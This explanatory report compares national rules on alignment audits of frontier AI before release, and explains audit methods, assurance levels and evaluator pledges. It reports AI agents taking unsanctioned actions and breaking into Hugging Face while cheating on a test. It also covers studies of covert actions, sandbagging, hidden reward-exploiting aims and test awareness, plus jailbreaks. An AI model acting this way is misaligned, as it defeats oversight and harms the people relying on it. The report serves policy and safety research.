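# How countries differ in requiring alignment audits of frontier AI before release

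## What it means for a state to require an alignment audit

A state requires an alignment audit of a frontier model when its law obliges someone to carry one out before the public gets the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has harmful tendencies or hidden aims, and the investigators must be able to report findings unfavourable to the company that built it. A harmful tendency is a pattern in what the model does without anyone steering it towards harm, such as deceiving users, going beyond its task or resisting correction.

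Governments in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia have all begun work on testing frontier models in some form. Much of this work measures what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or help make a weapon. Legal systems differ on whether anyone must also test what it tends to do. The worst outcome at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems at that time were not capable enough to pose this risk but were improving in the relevant areas.

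### From training to release

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The usual legal measure of a model's scale is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, known as FLOP.

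The first stage of training gives a model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions, work through hard problems and refuse some requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, rather than from model size alone. This is a problem for early testing, because the model may be much weaker after the first stage than when customers get it.

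Engineers then put the model into a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act as an agent. The company's own staff often use the model before anyone else does, which researchers call internal deployment. The company then releases the model to customers and usually keeps changing it afterwards.

Nobody writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so testing is necessary. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, pointed out that a developer could unintentionally produce a model with skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design.

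### How states came to test models

Developers know their models best, but they also want to sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. National security gave governments another reason to require audits, since a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

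The United Kingdom set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and replaced it that November with the AI Safety Institute, which the OECD describes as the first government-backed body of its kind and the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The institute was launched at a summit at Bletchley Park, where ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. China was not part of that agreement. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), called for tests of "potentially harmful capabilities" before and after deployment. It did not mention tendencies, and it left the legal form to each country. By April 2024 the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, had tested one model before release and several public ones. The American institute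 signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes. The British one replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" early in the year. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises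 voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

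### Four checks that go by the name of safety testing

Laws and press reports use "safety testing" for at least four different activities. Suppose a model is working in a company's computer network that includes a server it has no permission to enter.

A capability evaluation can show whether a model is able to break into a server. The testers set up a server with a flaw, instruct the model to get in, and count how often it succeeds. A refusal would hide the skill they want to measure, so developers frequently give the American centre versions with reduced or no safeguards, as NIST explains.

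An alignment evaluation tests whether the model breaks into a server without being asked. The testers assign an ordinary job, such as repairing a program that keeps crashing, and leave the server within reach, perhaps with a password on it that would make the job easier. A break-in counts as a failure here, whereas in a capability evaluation it is the result the testers requested. Shevlane and colleagues set out this distinction in 2023, between what a model can do and its propensity to do it. They told evaluators to look for behaviours including resistance to shutdown, the pursuit of long-term goals that no developer or user supplied, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems against human interests.

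A result that shows no misbehavior is harder to interpret in an alignment evaluation. The model may have stayed out of the server because it has no tendency to enter, because it lacked the skill, or because something revealed that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing test settings from real use more often than before.

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 cyber tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about one in twelve), according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute identified no real-world harm. The agents had internet access, credentials and reduced safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often such actions would occur in ordinary use. But the results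 do show that a test of an agent's skill can also provide evidence about its tendencies if someone reads the full record of what it did.

In safeguard testing, testers try to get past the barriers that the developer has put around the model. If a filter blocks requests for a break-in, for example, the testers play a hostile user and try to get such a request past it. In its exercise of April 2024, the AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of public models with basic "jailbreaks", its word for prompts that defeat them. The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Even a perfect filter would do little about a model that breaks in unasked, since there is no malicious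 request to block. The literature does not always separate safeguard testing from alignment evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, list resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment evaluation should cover.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own plan or the law. Most large developers have a safety framework, a written plan for identifying, testing and managing severe risks. If the company promised in its plan to run a break-in test before release and have a director sign the result, the auditor looks for the test record and the signature. The auditor may never run the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation. They want audits of frontier developers to include both. With verification alone, a company whose plan doesn't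 mention break-ins the model attempts without being asked can pass even if nobody has looked for them.

### One developer and six questions

An invented company, Larkmoor, helps show how legal systems differ. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue of $2 billion, so most rules would not exempt it for being too small. The model's weights are closed, so they stay on servers Larkmoor controls and customers use the model through an interface. Larkmoor can therefore still change or withdraw the model after release, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Larkmoor sells the model as an agent with tools, including a web browser and a command line, and plans to release it on 1 March 2027 in every jurisdiction compared here.

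Six questions settle what each of those jurisdictions would demand of it.

1. Which models are covered? Researchers tend to define the frontier by performance. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk than spending or computing power does. Legislators often count training FLOP instead, a figure that Larkmoor knows before anyone has tested anything.

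2. What must be tested? The answer may be any of the four checks or none. The American centre's remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts the focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Covert malicious behaviour comes up there too, but in connection with adversaries' systems.

3. Who tests? It may be Larkmoor's staff, a private evaluator or a state body. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. The private firms also depend on the companies' goodwill: the Associated Press notes that developers can limit their access or dispense with their evaluations.

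4. When? A rule tied to public release misses the period of internal deployment, in which Larkmoor's agent could already break into a server. A rule tied only to the first release misses later updates. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation before and during training, before deployment and after it, partly because users find new applications that no tester thought of.

5. With what access? A tester who has only the public product sees the model and its filter together, and cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the filter is good. New York's state-run testing programme, which began in November 2026, can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A tester with the unfiltered model, its training records and the staff who built it can find out much more.

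6. What follows a bad result? Larkmoor might have to do nothing, publish the finding, repair the model, or hold back the release.

### Five levels of duty

The answers to these questions combine into rules of very different force. Five levels cover the range.

| Level of duty | What Larkmoor must do | Consequence for the unasked break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing, though it may let a state body test the model | The state body can look for it if Larkmoor agrees |
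| Published framework | Write a safety framework, publish it and follow it | Outsiders can read whether Larkmoor plans to look for it |
| Self-evaluation | Test the model and document the results | Larkmoor's own staff must look for it, if the rule extends to tendencies |
| Outside audit | Admit an independent evaluator | Someone outside the company examines the model, or only the records |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission | An authority can keep the model off the market until Larkmoor has fixed it |

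In the United States, approaches put forward in 2026 ranged from voluntary government access to compulsory testing. President Trump's order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced by Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release and after substantial modifications. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its 30-day deadline, which it could extend by another 30 days, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,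 proposed going further, with compulsory tests by state agencies or licensed third parties that cover internal training and use as well as release. He also wants a power to block training or deployment when safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Neither the bill nor Amodei's proposal is law.

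The level of duty and the kind of check vary independently, so an outside audit can be compulsory and still be a compliance audit. The Gottheimer bill would impose the highest level of duty, but its reviewers would examine capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Larkmoor could satisfy them without anyone checking what its agent does unprompted. The British institute is at the lowest level, with no legal power to demand a model, yet it counted unsanctioned actions in its July tests.

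On a strict reading, a state requires an alignment audit only if its law covers the model's tendencies and requires someone who does not answer to the developer to conduct the investigation or review it. A law that requires developers to evaluate these tendencies themselves meets only the first condition, though it comes much closer than one that requires them to publish a plan.

### Why the European Union and three US states are in the comparison

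This report treats the European Union as a country because its AI Act binds developers directly in all member states, and a comparison of France with Germany would miss the rule that governs both. The Bletchley signatories also listed the Union beside France, Germany and Italy, and a footnote to the UK government's statement extends "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their own powers.

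In the United States, federal testing is voluntary, but some states have imposed duties by statute. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, came first and has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, two months before Larkmoor's planned release, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget. A comparison limited to national governments would find no American duty for Larkmoor to publish anything about its model's risks.

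## How an alignment audit is done, by whom and with what access

An alignment audit has seven steps. The auditors state the harmful tendency they are looking for, obtain access to the model, test its behaviour in realistic settings, inspect its training data and internals, review the developer's own evidence, judge how serious the findings are, and report. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out in January 2026, so they skip the middle steps.

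### Stating what to look for

The first step in an alignment audit is to turn a general worry into specific claims that auditors can test, since nobody can test the bare claim that a model is "aligned". For example, auditors can test the claim that Larkmoor's agent has never entered a server without permission while the company's own staff were using the agent, because the logs would show an entry.

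Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, did this for a pilot at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names the worry as subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI's summary of the pilot, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, divides the worry into four claims:

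- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The evidence for each claim sits in a different place, so the list also settles what access Apollo needs.

An audit that targets one kind of misalignment can miss others. For example, auditors who search for subversion may overlook a model that flatters its users into bad decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October 2026. The assessment OpenAI agreed to a month later covers a single training run, its largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

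### Obtaining access and testing behaviour

The auditor and the developer then agree on what the auditor may see and use. According to Brundage and colleagues, they currently do this mostly through individually negotiated contracts under strict confidentiality, and the terms vary widely.

Once they have access, the auditors give Larkmoor's agent its ordinary repair job in a copy of a company network, where it can reach the forbidden server. They run the job many times and change one thing at a time: whether the instructions mention the server, whether the job is possible without it, or whether the agent has reason to think anyone is watching. Then they read the full record, including the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A break-in that the agent planned there and left out of its final report is far more worrying than one it disclosed.

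In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI ran a large experiment of this kind, reported by Schoen and colleagues in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against such conduct, then tested it on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The drop cannot be credited entirely to the training, because the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour.

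One clear case in a behavioural test is enough to show that a model has a tendency, but such tests are much worse at showing that a model lacks one. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings the testers did not try. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, added that the results get noisier as testers move from a single model to several agents working together.

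The tests can also cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. An auditor testing whether an agent breaks into servers has to make sure the agent can reach only the auditor's own servers.

### Inspecting training data and internals

A model can behave well in every test and still have learned a goal that would make it behave badly in other situations. Auditors can look for such a goal by searching the training data for material that might have taught it, or by examining the activity inside the network as it runs. Researchers call the second method interpretability.

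In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such audits work by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking teams to find it without being told what it was. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems developers often use to score a model's answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. The researchers generated documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher marks to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on these documents. Further training taught it to exploit some of the flaws. The model then also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim rather than just a set of specific behaviors.

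Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the aim. They searched the data, used prompts designed to reveal the aim, and applied sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal activity into parts that people can label. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the aim.

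This is the best-known argument for giving auditors deep access, but one team's failure is weak evidence about what prompting alone can do. The search was also made easier because the aim came from written documents, which left evidence in the data. If a model picks up an aim because a certain kind of cheating happened to earn rewards, there may be no such document to find.

Auditors did worse in a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities by underperforming under certain conditions. A second group tried to identify the sandbaggers by prompting the models, examining their internals and training them further, but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but training sometimes improved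 the honest models too, so improvement alone did not show that a model had been sandbagging. Larkmoor's auditors should therefore ask for permission to retrain a copy of the model as well as to inspect it.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Larkmoor will have run its own tests, and it has far more records than an outsider could produce in a few weeks. Auditors can rerun a sample of those tests, look for behaviours the company never tested for, and compare the results with the safety case, which is the developer's structured argument that the model is safe enough. This exposes gaps and cherry-picked results, but not records that the company never gave them.

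*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work on site at OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December 2026. The pilot's purpose is to find out how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The team will have transcripts from earlier training and test runs and documentation of the safety case.

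An inquiry in the summer of 2026 showed how much material investigators may have to read. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also acknowledged that the field lacks good methods for understanding the aims of many agents acting together.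 This outside review did examine what deployed agents were trying to do, but only after the break-in.

### Judging severity and reporting

Suppose the auditors find that Larkmoor's agent entered the forbidden server in 3 runs out of 200. That count alone doesn't show much about why it did so. The agent may have misread its permissions if the instructions were ambiguous, but that is hard to believe if it deleted the log entry afterwards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how METR approaches incidents: it examines transcripts, interviews employees and studies the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. These steps help to distinguish an isolated failure from a symptom of a wider problem.

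Even with excellent access, experts may disagree at this point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers on both sides remained unsure.

The report should then give the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence readers can place in it. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They want the full text to go to the board and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. Such a delay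 is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit in the meantime, but users may need to know about a model's tendency to deceive before the developer has found a remedy.

### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor with access only to the public interface can catch misbehaviour that ordinary customers could encounter, but cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of its filters or examine models that the company uses only internally.

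A version of the model without safeguards removes the first of these problems. METR had one when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) lists access to the final model and a "railfree" version, both through an interface, as well as the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It does not list weights, training data or staff interviews. METR set out to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it chose to treat the results. This was mainly a capability evaluation, although the raw chain of thought can also show what a model was trying to do. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

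Auditors with access to internals and training records can look for the causes of a model's behavior, as the three successful teams did in Anthropic's exercise. They can also check that the model under test is the one customers get. Developers worry about theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. Brundage and colleagues point to arrangements from other industries, such as the isolated "clean rooms" that companies use to examine each other's books before a merger. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried out a technical method with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. It runs evaluations inside a protected area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far it has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

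Auditors with access to staff and premises can learn things that nobody wrote down. An engineer may know that the company dropped a test after it gave an awkward result. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Interviews can't reveal what employees don't know, and they reveal little if the employer picks who may speak.

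### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same model can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditors checked and how much they took on the company's word. The cost estimates are also theirs, and they describe them as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors need | What could still escape them |
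|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; samples of training data and logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in systems they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
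| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen |

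In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as expected to be achievable by the middle of the year. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4, the top level, borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

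The levels cover much more than alignment. Unintended behaviour, including the pursuit of a wrong goal, is one of four kinds of risk in the scheme, alongside deliberate misuse, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. An AAL-1 audit consists largely of tests for dangerous capabilities and limited attempts to get round the safeguards. Investigating sandbagging and other behaviour that is hard to detect belongs to AAL-2, because it draws on model internals. A law that required an AAL-1 audit of Larkmoor could easily leave its agent's unprompted behaviour unexamined. AAL-2 therefore looks like the minimum for an adequate alignment audit.

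Brundage and colleagues set several conditions for these audits. Auditors must be free to choose their own criteria and to widen the search in response to what they find. Their pay must not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must not directly hold shares in the company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. An audit result should lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, though there is no agreement yet on how large a change counts as material. Most developers need to take part, or the careful ones bear costs that their rivals avoid.

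### A state institute, a licensed body or a hired firm

The AAL scheme does not specify who does the audit. For Larkmoor, the three main candidates are a state institute, a private body with a public licence, and a firm that Larkmoor hires itself.

| | State institute | Licensed private body | Firm the developer hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Takes no fee from the developer, but answers to politicians | Can lose its licence for poor work; may still need the developer's fees | Needs the developer's goodwill to be hired again |
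| Skill | Strong on national security; pays less than the companies do | Can combine specialists from several organisations | As good as the developer wants it to be |
| Capacity | Limited by its budget | Can grow if the law creates demand | Can start at once |
| Secrecy | Staff can hold security clearances | Works under contract; rival developers may fear leaks | Works under contract, often on terms the developer wrote |

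Where testing is voluntary, a state institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, which limits its independence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the American centre calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she doubts that its evaluations are free of the industry's influence. If the law required testing, the institute would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill, but a government that wants its own country's companies to win could still put pressure on it.

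Licensed auditors of frontier AI are still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Some US states are developing licensing schemes. Licensing addresses incompetence and fraud, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. This problem has recurred in other industries where companies choose their auditors. In finance, a common warning sign is a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialised AI auditor would find it hard to keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend directly on the companies they audit.

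Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

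A licensed body is more promising for routine audits than a hired firm or a state institute, provided that someone other than the developer assigns it and controls its pay. Otherwise, apart from its licence, it differs little from a hired firm. State institutes remain the natural choice for tests that need classified knowledge, for instance about weapons.

### Whether there are enough auditors

A common objection to compulsory audits is that too few people could carry them out. Hatheway's figures support this objection, showing that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. Many of the remaining experts own shares in those labs. The same few nonprofits appear in nearly every announcement, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies may make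 the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Brundage and colleagues reply that no single organisation needs all the skills. A lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract parts of it to security testers, law firms, accountants and university groups. People who have recently left a frontier company could help with narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Automation could do some of the routine work, although the Hugging Face inquiry suggests that AI agents are not yet reliable enough to read evidence unsupervised.

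Audits would also need fewer people than the objection implies. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Teams of that size at all six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 would total 36 people. That is a lower limit, since each company has several models and the teams would need specialists, but a country with a large technology industry wouldn't struggle to train that many. Finding someone to pay them may be harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model". The shortage is a good reason to begin with the few most capable models and phase in the deeper levels, rather than to have no duty at all. Without a duty, there is little demand for auditors and few people will train for the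 work.

### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI referred to "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

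Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic may redact only narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain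 details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. METR was then the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Before METR's report on research speed appeared on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others to speed up too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The report is not a test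 of the September pledge, though, because the project had begun earlier and let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the embedded team has better terms on paper.

In October, early in its preparations for outside assessments, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

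These pilots are closer in subject matter to an alignment audit than most earlier outside work, since Apollo, METR and Transluce will all examine what models tend to do or how well OpenAI checks it. But their access is limited, and Transluce says its own is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides on every request for more access. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has cleared in advance, and it can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

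Anthropic has done much of what it promised, at least for one evaluator, while OpenAI has so far delivered something narrower. OpenAI's outside assessors secured the right to tell the public about the limits of their work. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a finding, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get. But Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

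## The European Union: a legal duty to evaluate, detailed in a code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of sufficiently powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. This is a legal duty, unlike the pledges of September 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI could word as they liked. The Act gives little detail on how to meet the duty, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the Union's executive), enforces the duty.

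### When Larkmoor's model comes under the Act

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which is risk tied to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the Union market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkmoor's model took 3 × 10^26, thirty times as much. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers.

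Under Article 52, Larkmoor must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice would probably be due before training ends and long before the release on 1 March 2027. Larkmoor may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its scale, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Most of the Act applies once a company places a model on the Union market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, Larkmoor could come under the Act as soon as its engineers start using the agent for their own work.

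### What the law itself requires

Article 55 gives Larkmoor four duties. It must evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

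Article 55, which creates the duty, doesn't mention alignment. The closest the Act comes is recital 110, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty. This one supports reading "systemic risks" to include a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commission reads the Act this way too. When enforcement began, it named loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

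Recital 114 adds that developers should evaluate a model, particularly before they first place it on the market. They can do this through "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. So under the text of the Act alone, Larkmoor could do all the testing itself.

Larkmoor's lawyers might also argue that an agent that enters one forbidden server is a nuisance rather than a systemic risk. Nothing in Article 55 rules out this argument, but it is weak for a product with many customers, because every copy of the model has the same tendency.

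### How the Code brings in a model's tendencies

Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the one for general-purpose models appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of such models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the general wording of Article 55 into ten commitments, each with detailed measures.

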